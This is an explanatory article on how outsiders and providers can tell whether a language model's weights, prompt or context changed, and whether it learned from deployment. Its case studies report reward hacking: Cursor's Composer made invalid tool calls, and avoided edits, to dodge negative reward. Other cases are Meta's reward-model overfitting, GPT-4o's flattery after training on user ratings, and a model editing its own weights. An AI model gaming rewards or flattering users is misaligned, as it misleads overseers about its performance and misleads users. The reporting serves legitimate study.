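The LoRA row covers only updates to the model's final matrix, W. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to an existing matrix, so W becomes W + AB. Finlayson and colleagues suggest looking for this difference between old and new outputs, but leave an efficient method to future work. Developers often apply LoRA to other matrices instead. In the benchmark that Chauvin and colleagues built for logprob tracking, LoRA altered only the attention layers, which leaves W and the output subspace unchanged. The output-subspace test would put that update in the second row, the same row as a hidden prompt change.

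"Full fine-tuning" in the last row is too specific, because serving another model under the same name or storing W at lower precision would also change the subspace. The server's code can also move outputs off the line. If it always adds 1 to the third token's logit, the tiny model's (1, 2, 3) becomes (1, 2, 4), which is what the new W gave. A second prompt with h = 2 distinguishes the two explanations, because the server's addition gives (2, 4, 7) and the new W gives (2, 4, 8). Once the tester has excluded such additions, a new subspace is strong evidence of a parameter update, because no prompt, document or stored note can change the subspace.

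"No update" in the first row applies only to the prompts the tester tried. Training could have changed the model's response to one rare phrase and left the rest almost untouched. An unchanged subspace also doesn't prove that W is the same. If W goes from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 4, 6), every output stays on the same line. In a model with thousands of dimensions, ordinary training is very unlikely to change W without changing the subspace.

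### Getting the log probabilities

APIs that return log probabilities usually do so for only the few most likely tokens, but the output-subspace test needs more than d of them. Finlayson and colleagues overcame this limit with logit bias, an option that lets developers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Suppose a tester adds 20 to a rare token's score, and its log probability comes out 3 above that of the token that is normally most likely. Without the addition, it would have been 17 below.

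If the API returns five tokens at a time, the tester can do this for four rare tokens per request, so one complete output takes about 25,000 requests. The estimated price of mapping the whole subspace of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo was $512, or $2,724 if the server's replies varied between requests. Later checks cost less because they need only slightly more than d token values. They need more than d because some mixture of the stored outputs can always match d values.

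Access has narrowed since then. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach. In theory, logit bias alone is enough to recover a complete output, but it would take about 800,000 requests. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs without logit bias.

Their follow-up, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), describes OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still offered log probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds. That seems slightly too strong, because Chauvin and colleagues also got them from xAI. Still, outside testers can no longer run the output-subspace test on most commercial models.

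### Later work on signatures

A provider could also hide a new model by mapping the old model's subspace and adjusting the new model's outputs to lie inside it. The 2025 paper therefore proposes a signature that is harder to forge. Just before the final matrix, nearly all current models rescale their internal numbers to a fixed length, which puts them on the surface of a sphere. The final matrix then stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Someone who knows the ellipse can check an output by reversing the stretching and seeing whether the result has the right length.

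Finlayson and colleagues tested this on outputs from four open-weight models, after moving each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces. The model that had produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 model from the last version saved before it.

The ellipse can reveal slightly more than the subspace. Models usually multiply the rescaled numbers by a set of trained weights before applying W, and changing those weights would change the ellipse but not the subspace. However, the check still uses only the last layers, so it can't distinguish a hidden prompt change from an update to earlier layers.

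It is also impractical for most outsiders. Collecting enough outputs to find the ellipse would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers roughly extrapolate that fitting the ellipse for the larger model would then take thousands of years. They suggest that providers could instead give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes over whether a model had produced a harmful output. Because each token carries its own signature, a forger might still splice genuine outputs from many conversations into a false one.

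*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the order of the tokens from most to least likely, not their probabilities. A given W makes most orders impossible. For example, with a random matrix for seven tokens and three internal numbers, only 352 of the 5,040 orders could occur. A tester who has a copy of W can check whether some h would produce the order the API returned.

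This test can detect very small changes to the weights. The researchers gave Pythia 70M a single training step, which changed each weight by at most about 0.0001. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 complete rankings they had collected before the step.

Partial rankings also work, but they have to be long. To tell the 8-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from its Instruct version, which had further training, the researchers needed the order of the top 2,481 tokens, but the APIs in the OpenRouter survey returned at most 20. The tester also needs a copy of W, so the method suits open-weight models at commercial hosts better than closed models. Like the ellipse, it can't detect a change that leaves W the same, because whether an order is possible depends on W alone.

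### Copying a prompt into the weights

Even unlimited access to a model's answers might not settle whether a prompt or the weights changed. Developers can deliberately train a model to behave as if a prompt were present, a technique called context distillation. They run the model with the prompt C, record its probabilities for many questions, and train a copy to give the same probabilities without C. If x is a question and y an answer, the training minimises the average over the questions of

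KL( p(y | C, x; θ_old) ‖ p(y | x; θ_new) )

KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

The shop that sorts complaints by its own codes could use this training to stop sending its three examples with every request. The model would then label a complaint about a wet parcel K7 without the examples in its context. The shop's customers couldn't tell whether the label came from examples in a hidden prompt or from changed weights.

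The copy rarely matches the prompted model perfectly, and it is most likely to differ on questions unlike those in the training set. A tester can look for these differences only if they have saved the prompted model's answers to similar questions. A hidden prompt also takes up context, so the reported number of input tokens may rise if the provider counts it. The output-subspace test can detect the training if W changed. If the developers kept W fixed and trained only the earlier layers, the outputs would stay in the old subspace.

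### A context written as a weight change

Dherin and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction. They don't train anything, but calculate a weight change that would reproduce the effect of a context. Language models consist of many blocks, each with an attention layer, which combines information from the context, followed by a small neural network. Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, a_C its output with the context, and M the first matrix in the small network. The weight change is

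ΔM = M(a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The proof takes one line. Since aᵀa / ‖a‖² = 1, multiplying the new matrix by a gives

(M + ΔM) a = M a + M(a_C − a) = M a_C

The rest of the block therefore receives exactly what it would have received with the context. The formula holds only if a is non-zero and the attention layer feeds straight into M. Real blocks also have a skip connection, which carries the attention layer's output past the small network. The full theorem handles this by changing a bias as well. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text, later blocks and a common form of normalisation.

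Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to complete models with current designs. They tested it on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. In one test, they prompted the model for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. When they removed the prompt and altered the weights instead, the model produced almost the same logits and chose the same tokens. They had to calculate new weights for every token of the answer, and the basic formula was unstable at low numerical precision.

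A small example shows why one set of weights isn't enough. Suppose M is the single row (2, 3), and the same context affects three questions:

| Question | a | a_C | Correct result with the context | Weights for question 1: (5, 3) | Best fixed weights: (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 7 | 8 | 8 |

For the first question, the formula gives ΔM = (3, 0), so the new weights are (5, 3). These weights reproduce the context's effect on that question but get the other two wrong. No fixed weights can get all three right, because the first two questions require (5, 5), which gives a wrong answer of 10 for the third. The weights with the smallest total squared error are (4, 4), which are off by 1 on each question.

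Dherin and colleagues used the same least-squares method to calculate what they call a "thought patch", a single weight change that stands in for a context. They tested it on a one-block model trained on simple regression problems. As they went from 1 to 100 questions to calculate the patch, it also became accurate on questions it hadn't been fitted to. This supports the idea that a weight change can closely imitate a prompt, but it is little evidence of how well one patch would work in a large model.

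### Objections to calling this learning

The stored weights stay the same, and the server never calculates ΔM when it answers a question, so this isn't learning in the narrow sense, although the original paper's title, *Learning without training*, suggests that the model learns from its context.

Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight changes give the same output, so the formula doesn't identify a unique change inside the model. They chose theirs partly because it was small and stable. The formula also gives a ΔM for any context, including a page of random words, even if those words make the answers worse.

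Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of adding tokens one at a time as a form of gradient descent, the procedure that training uses. Each step reduces a "loss" of the form trace(Δᵢᵀ M), where Δᵢ comes from the change in the attention layer's output. But this loss doesn't compare a prediction with a correct answer. Any sequence of matrices can be written in this form by choosing each Δᵢ to match the next step, so the form alone isn't evidence that the model is learning from its mistakes.

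Their experiments provide better evidence. When they fine-tuned a model on the examples in a context, the error fell in much the same way as when the model read them, and the real and calculated weight changes pointed in similar directions. The task was again simple regression, with pairs of numbers as tokens. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises earlier work on this idea for using such number pairs when in-context learning normally involves text. The Gemma tests used text, but they only confirmed that the calculated weight changes reproduce the outputs, and did not compare them with the changes produced by training.

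A changed context and changed weights can both produce the same answers to a limited set of questions. An investigator who sees only those answers can't tell which changed, and repeating the questions won't help. The investigator needs evidence about the context or the weights themselves.

### Snapshot names, fingerprints and changelogs

The easiest such evidence to get is the provider's own record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let developers request a fixed version of a model, but their developer documentation in 2025 promised slightly different things:

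| Provider | Fixed versions | Names that can move to a newer version | What a response can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Short names, such as gpt-4o | The model and, in one of its APIs, a "system fingerprint" |
| Anthropic | Snapshots that stay the same and are identical on every platform | Aliases without a date | The model |
| Google | "Stable" versions that usually don't change | Names ending in "latest", normally with two weeks' notice | The model version |

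Companies revise these terms, so a developer should check the current wording and keep a dated copy. All three also publish changelogs or release notes. These are most useful when the provider can switch a model name to a new snapshot, because they may show that a product received new weights on a certain day even though nobody edited its code. The developer can confirm this by replaying old requests to both the old and the new snapshot, if the provider still offers the old one.

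A provider that names a snapshot promises to keep the model the same, but not everything else that affects its answers. For example, Anthropic could have kept that promise in August and September 2025 even while faulty servers made Claude's answers worse.

OpenAI's system fingerprint is a code that identifies the configuration of the servers behind a response. A new fingerprint means that OpenAI has changed the configuration, but the change may be in the software or hardware rather than the weights. OpenAI assigns the fingerprint and customers can't calculate it from the weights, so an unchanged one shows only that OpenAI reports the same configuration. The fingerprint is still worth saving with every response, because if it and the answers change within the same hour, the developer can ask OpenAI about that specific change.

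Independent monitoring provides some support for these promises. Between June and December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on OpenAI's own API, but they did detect one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. The Azure endpoint may have moved to another snapshot or to different hardware. Some hosts don't promise much stability. Nebius told the researchers that it makes changes regularly.

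Unlike monitoring, a changelog can identify the cause of a change, as Together AI's did when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model. But a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing changed, because companies don't have to list everything.

### Hashes of the weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can compare the weights directly. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing even one weight produces a different code. If they record the hash in January and get the same one in June, the file is the same for all practical purposes.

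A different hash shows that the file has changed, but not necessarily the weights, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. If the hashes differ, the developer should compare the weights themselves. The developer should also hash any separate LoRA files, because the serving software can add these to the main weights when it starts.

Even a matching hash doesn't prove that the server used that file for a particular answer. The software might compress the weights while loading them, or a router might send the request to another machine. Customers can't calculate the hash of a closed model, but the provider could publish one for each snapshot without revealing the weights. This would commit the provider to a particular file, and an auditor with access could later check whether the file had changed. Customers would still depend on the auditor to learn which weights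 the servers ran.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can supply part of the missing evidence through a procedure called remote attestation. In outline, it works like this:

1. The processor starts the serving software in a protected area of memory and calculates a hash of that software.
2. The software loads the weights and calculates their hash.
3. The processor signs a report containing both hashes, with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
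4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.
5. The customer sends the request through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so that the provider can't quietly pass it to another machine.

This could close the gap left by the output-subspace test. If the report also includes a hash of the system prompt, a customer who gets different answers can see whether the prompt or the weights changed, without reading either. If neither hash has changed, the cause is probably in the rest of the context, the settings or the hardware.

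The customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's resistance to tampering. Someone also has to inspect the serving software, because the attestation report proves which program ran but not that the program works as claimed. A carelessly written program could hash one weight file and use another to generate answers. A new weight hash wouldn't show whether the provider had trained the model, compressed it or replaced it.

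### Checking the computation

A provider can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it calculated an answer with particular weights, without revealing them. The customer doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware, but the proofs are slow to produce. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a 2024 system called zkLLM takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and many commercial models are much larger.

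TOPLOC, a 2025 method, takes much less computation. With each answer, the provider sends a compact code calculated from some of the model's internal numbers. A checker who has the same weights repeats the calculation and compares the codes. TOPLOC uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar codes for similar numbers, because different hardware rounds differently and even a tiny difference would completely change an ordinary hash. A small enough parameter update could therefore pass as rounding error, so the checker has to find out how small a change the method can detect in that model.

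Both methods need the provider's cooperation. A checker must also know which context the provider used, or at least have a hash of it. Otherwise the provider could add a line to the system prompt and still supply a valid proof that the answer came from the old weights.

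## Deciding whether a weight change was learning

A provider can change a model's weights without teaching it anything. Someone who has confirmed that the weights changed still has to find out whether training on data caused the change. If it did, they can ask whether the model learned from deployment, meaning that some of the data came from people using the product.

| What produced the update | Was it learning? | Was it learning from deployment? |
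|---|---|---|
| Compression | No | No |
| Replacement by a separately developed model | Not by the old model | Only if the provider trained the new model on data from the product |
| Safety patch | Yes, if the provider trained the model | Only if some examples came from real use |
| Scheduled retraining | Yes | Depends on the data |
| Continuing training on user interactions | Yes | Yes |

A safety patch can also be a new filter or a line in the system prompt, in which case the weights stay the same.

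You can tell little about a new release's origin from its name. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2.5 model on the same open-weight model as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The difference between them therefore comes from training, not a new base model. But Cursor could have continued from Composer 2's weights or started again from Kimi K2.5. If it started again, Composer 2.5 would lack anything Composer 2 had learned from its users, unless Cursor repeated that training.

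The size of the change isn't a reliable guide either. Suppose a compressed file can store the values 0.2 and 0.3 but nothing in between, so everything from 0.15 to 0.25 becomes 0.2. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, trained 4-bit models while keeping each weight inside its rounding interval. They write each weight as

w = ŵ + M tanh(u)

where ŵ is the stored value, M is the available room and u is the number that training adjusts. Since tanh(u) always lies between −1 and 1, a weight stored as 0.2 could move to 0.23 but never far enough to round to 0.3.

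The models learned 83–99% of a collection of real facts through weight changes so small that rounding the new weights gives back the released file. The operator can undo the training by subtracting a separate update file. An investigator who hashed only the released file would therefore miss the learning. These results come from a single preprint.

A training log can look normal even when the model learned little. Liu and colleagues taught a model eight Python libraries one at a time. Accuracy rose by about 10.7 percentage points on libraries where it started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on the one where it started at 31.1%. The training loss fell normally in both cases.

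### Evidence of learning from deployment

Three findings together would make a strong case that a model had learned from its users:

1. The new behaviour persists in a fresh session with stored memory and search off.
2. It depends on specific data from the product, such as a code that only users have typed.
3. It is absent from a copy that the provider trained in the same way but without those data.

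The first finding excludes many products that appear to learn. In Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a user gives a thumbs-down to an order count that wrongly includes test orders. After a person approves a lesson about this, the software stores it. When another user asks about a different period, the agent correctly answers 5,451 instead of 5,734. Snowflake compares the method to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences, but Snowflake's method doesn't change the model's weights.

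Some tests of "continual learning" also don't change the weights. For example, the first version of Continual Learning Bench tested saved conversations and notes, according to AI Engineer.

Even if the behaviour persists without memory or search, the model may have learned it from a book or a website. Connecting the behaviour to the product's users also requires the other two findings.

### Planted markers

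A membership inference attack tests whether a text was in the training data by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this can't provide convincing evidence that the text was used, because nobody outside the company knows how the model would have behaved without it.

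Suppose a newspaper finds that a model predicts one of its articles very well. The model's developer may have trained on the article, but the article may also be easy to predict, or other websites may have quoted it. Comparing it with articles published after the training cutoff doesn't show which explanation is right, because those articles describe different events.

A randomly chosen marker avoids this difficulty. The newspaper could pick a nine-digit number at random and add it to the article before publication. Later, it asks how likely the model finds that number compared with the alternatives. If X is the set of possible markers and the model has never encountered the chosen one,

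P(marker ranks in the top k) ≤ k / |X|

The real number has a 0.1% chance of ranking first against 999 random alternatives by luck. The newspaper doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

Planting a marker is easy, but the model may not memorise it. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues inserted made-up passages into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They couldn't detect passages that appeared 100 times in a book. When passages of 100 tokens appeared 1,000 times, the detection method reached an AUC of 0.748, where 0.5 is guessing. Larger models tend to memorise more, but the method needs the model's token probabilities, which many APIs don't provide.

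A marker in a private conversation may never reach training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta selects conversations to retrain its social chatbots. The software filters out information that could identify someone, removes prompts that closely resemble one another, and keeps only part of the rest. One of these steps could easily remove a marker such as a repeated random number. So a user who finds no trace of a planted marker can't conclude that the provider doesn't train on conversations.

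The owner of a whole dataset can use a subtler marker. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) chose 250 random pairs of fairly common words and had GPT-5 edit 1,000 test questions so that the paired words appeared together more often. They then fine-tuned small models on the edited questions, had each model write 20,000 new questions, and checked whether the paired words appeared together unusually often.

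If 5% of all possible pairs pass the threshold for "unusually often", about 12 or 13 of the 250 chosen pairs should pass by chance. If 25 pass, the p-value is about 0.1%. The test detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% significance level and needed only the generated text. It also worked when the edited questions made up less than 5% of the training text.

Markers show that a company trained on some data, but not that those data caused a particular change in behaviour. A chatbot could have learned a marker from its users' conversations and become more polite because of something else in its training.

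### Withheld users and comparison training

A provider can test the effect of user data directly by leaving the conversations of some randomly chosen users out of training. Suppose a model correctly explains 20% of the in-house abbreviations at a group of companies, and the provider then trains it on conversations from a random half of those companies. If the new model explains 45% of the abbreviations at the companies included in training and 20% at the others, training on the conversations is the best explanation for the gap. The provider should randomise by company rather than by employee, because colleagues use the same abbreviations.

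This test can miss general changes. If the model learns from the conversations to give shorter answers, all users get shorter answers, including those whose data the provider left out, because they all use the same weights.

Comparison training can detect those changes too. The provider trains two groups of copies from the same weights and in the same way, but replaces the user data with other material for one group. Each group should contain several copies, because training runs can differ by chance. To test whether users' ratings matter, the provider could give both groups the same conversations but shuffle the ratings for one group. If only the copies trained on the real ratings become more flattering, the ratings caused the flattery.

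| Method | Who can use it | Main cost | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | Anyone whose text may enter training | Many repetitions, and access to token probabilities | Someone trained on the text or a copy of it |
| Dataset watermark | The dataset's owner | Editing the dataset and collecting 20,000 outputs | The model trained on the dataset |
| Withheld users | The provider | Losing some training data | Training on user data had effects specific to those users |
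| Comparison training | The provider, or anyone with the weights and data | At least one more training run | The data caused the change |

Training a comparison model from scratch takes a lot of computation. Meeus and colleagues' model was small, but training it took 240 Nvidia A100 processors 17 days, or about 98,000 processor-hours. Comparing two versions of a fine-tuning run takes much less computation, because both start from weights that are already trained.

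A provider's training log is weaker evidence than a comparison run. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner can forge a log that seems to show training without a particular record. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a conversation's absence from the log as proof that the provider never trained on it.

### Cursor's Tab and Composer models

Cursor retrains deployed models on user feedback much more often than most companies do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earn a high reward.

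In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones.

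Training uses the policy gradient, which tells the software how to adjust the weights θ:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

J is the average reward, π is the probability that the model takes action a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward. The formula uses actions from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting enough data took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

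The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49. The improvement could therefore come almost entirely from learning when not to make a suggestion. Cursor didn't compare the new model with a copy trained without the feedback, so other changes to the model could also have contributed.

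In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar method for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. They say that Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs its evaluations and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so a user who compares answers given a week apart could be comparing versions separated by more than 30 updates.

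In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give margins of error for these figures.

Composer also learned two habits that Cursor didn't want. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

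Without the training records, an investigator could easily have blamed something else. Faulty serving software can break tool calls, and a new line in the system prompt could cause a sudden increase in questions.

### Other systems that retrain on use

Meta trained 15 successive versions of the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. Most of the reward came from a model trained on human annotators' preferences. Meta also trained models to predict users' behaviour, and used two of these predictions, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to choose training examples.

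Nie and colleagues tested each new version for a week, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old one. They measured how often people used the chatbots (breadth) and how much those users engaged with them (depth). Seven of the eight versions after the launch improved on the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception, with breadth rising by only 0.05% and depth falling by 2.9%. A reward model, which scores answers during training, had scored the new version's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, and now try to keep the share of these comparisons that a new version wins near 60% and below 65%. A model can therefore learn from deployment and still get worse at what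 its developers wanted. Even the successful tests measured engagement, which can rise without the answers becoming more accurate or helpful.

Other companies have reported similar systems in less detail. According to ZenML, Shopify uses what it learns from production to update the weights of an agent that writes database queries, and has cut costs by 96% while matching or exceeding the quality of leading models. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory offers a platform for retraining open-weight models on feedback, and that its customers include Harvey, Rogo and Nvidia. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a small public example outside language models. Researchers collected 14 days of user interactions with a simulated computer desktop and uploaded new weights while fine-tuning was still running.

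These systems are probably still unusual. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that companies will adopt memory and revised instructions sooner than routine weight updates, partly because memory and instructions are easier to inspect and reverse.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 shows how user ratings can contribute to an unwanted change. The new version flattered users and sometimes validated their doubts, fuelled their anger or encouraged impulsive actions.

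OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user ratings score the candid answer at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.8.

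| Weight of user ratings in the total reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Training favours the candid answer until the ratings make up more than a third of the total, and then it favours the flattering answer. This switch can happen even if the users' taste and the main signal stay the same.

OpenAI's usual tests didn't stop the release. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. An A/B test that measures how much people like the answers can't be relied on to catch flattery, because many people like being flattered.

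Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. An improvement that someone noticed on Monday morning could have come from the new prompt, with the weights unchanged. To test the effect of the weights alone, OpenAI could give both versions of the model the same questions and the same system prompt, with stored memory off.

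The update also changed how the model used memory, which complicates the explanation. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The update was learning, because OpenAI had trained the model further, partly on ratings from ChatGPT users. It's less certain that the ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause it. Training a copy of the model without the new reward based on user ratings would test their effect directly.

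### When a model's answers come back

A model's answers can affect its later answers. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong opening date for a bridge and someone publishes the answer on a blog. If the assistant's search tool finds the blog, the assistant can repeat the date with more confidence and a citation, although its weights are unchanged. If the provider later trains a new version on that page, that version's weights can also encode the date. Turning search off would remove the error in the first case but not in the second.

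The answers can also get back into training through the provider's logs. Meta takes prompts from users' conversations, generates several new answers to each, and keeps the best one if its reward score is high enough. The next version trains on these answers. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a related loop, in which a deployed model trains on lessons from its interactions and the improved model then collects the next set of interactions.

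A small preference can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and the provider keeps 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the candid ones for training. If the next version reproduces the mix it trained on, the share of flattering answers becomes

p_new = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.4(1 − p))

This gives 60% after one round, 69% after two, 77% after three and 88% after five. The users' preferences don't change during these rounds. Real training also uses other data and rewards, which can slow or stop the growth.

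These loops make it harder to train a fair comparison copy. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishing a text can change other texts in the training data, even if the provider never trains on the original. A provider that removes the blog about the bridge but keeps three articles that quote it hasn't removed the blog's influence. The same problem arises if the provider removes users' conversations but keeps answers from an earlier model that was trained on those conversations.

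### Weights that change for one session

In test-time training, the software briefly trains a model while handling a request and then discards the weight changes. In the example of the shop that sorts complaints by its own codes, the software could take a few training steps on the three labelled complaints, use the new weights to label a fourth, and then restore the original weights.

This differs from in-context learning because the weights change. A developer can tell the two apart by deleting the examples from the context before asking about the fourth complaint. If the model still uses the shop's codes, the temporary weights must contain them. After the reset, the model can no longer use the codes.

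Test-time training fits the narrow definition of learning, because training on data updates the model's parameters. But the update wouldn't carry over to a new session, and a hash of the stored weights wouldn't change. So it makes sense to say the model learned for one session, and to reserve "learning from deployment" for changes that reach later sessions.

The boundary is less clear in experimental models that adjust some of their internal numbers as they read each token, because those numbers could count as either weights or working memory. The word "weights" can also mislead. *Learning, Fast and Slow* uses "fast weights" for an optimised context, which is text and not part of the model's parameters.

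A different difficulty arises when a program edits weights directly instead of training them. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes language-model agents that edit the weights of a large recommendation system in production. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights. Researchers gave the model access to its weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a workspace with the training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

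This edit wasn't learning under the narrow definition, because no training took place. But the model used graded answers to choose the edit, and it improved performance on problems the model hadn't seen, so someone more interested in the result than the method could reasonably call it learning. The improvement didn't accumulate, because every session began with the original weights. The evidence also covers only one family of models and only maths, and the three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves.

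### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

If a system is substantially modified, Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and in the technical documentation. A provider could therefore plan regular retraining within set limits, but an unplanned change in performance could require a new assessment.

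The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it isn't obvious whether the phrase covers an agent that only updates its notes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

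If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a plan might let a company use scans from additional hospitals to retrain software that detects lung tumours, provided the new version still finds a minimum share of tumours in a fixed test. The company would need a new application before using the software to detect a different disease.

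## Dividing a shift among several causes

Claude Code got new weights and a limit on answer length on the same day. Developers often combine changes too, moving to a new snapshot, rewriting their prompt for it and rebuilding their search index in one release. If the success rate then rises from 60% to 74%, comparing the old product with the new one shows the total gain of 14 points, but not how much each change contributed.

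### Crossed replay

A crossed replay sends the same requests to every combination of old and new parts. If the developer treats the prompt and the retrieved documents together as the context, there are four combinations. Suppose they give these success rates:

| | Old context | New context |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 60% | 58% |
| New weights | 66% | 74% |

The developer should run all four combinations over the same hours, in mixed order and with the same grader. Otherwise a fault on the provider's servers might affect only one of them and look like an effect of the weights or the context.

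If the model writes its own search queries, the developer also has to decide what "old context" means, because a model with new weights may write better queries and find better pages in the old index. If the developer lets the new model search a frozen copy of that index, the improvement counts toward the weights, but if they insert the passages recorded at the time, it counts toward the context. Either choice is reasonable, but the developer has to use the same one for all four combinations of old and new weights and context.

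Some combinations may fail for trivial reasons. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their company looked for a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering product. Two open-weight OpenAI models couldn't consistently produce the XML format the product required. As with GPT-4's code in 2023, the developer should count formatting failures separately from wrong content.

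### Which change gets the credit

If the developer counts the weights first, the new weights raise the success rate from 60% to 66%, a gain of 6 points, and the new context then adds 8. If the developer counts the context first, the new context lowers the rate from 60% to 58%, and the new weights then add 16. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 14 points. The 6 points are what the new weights would have gained if the context had stayed the same. The 16 points are what the developer would lose today by going back to the old weights and keeping the new context.
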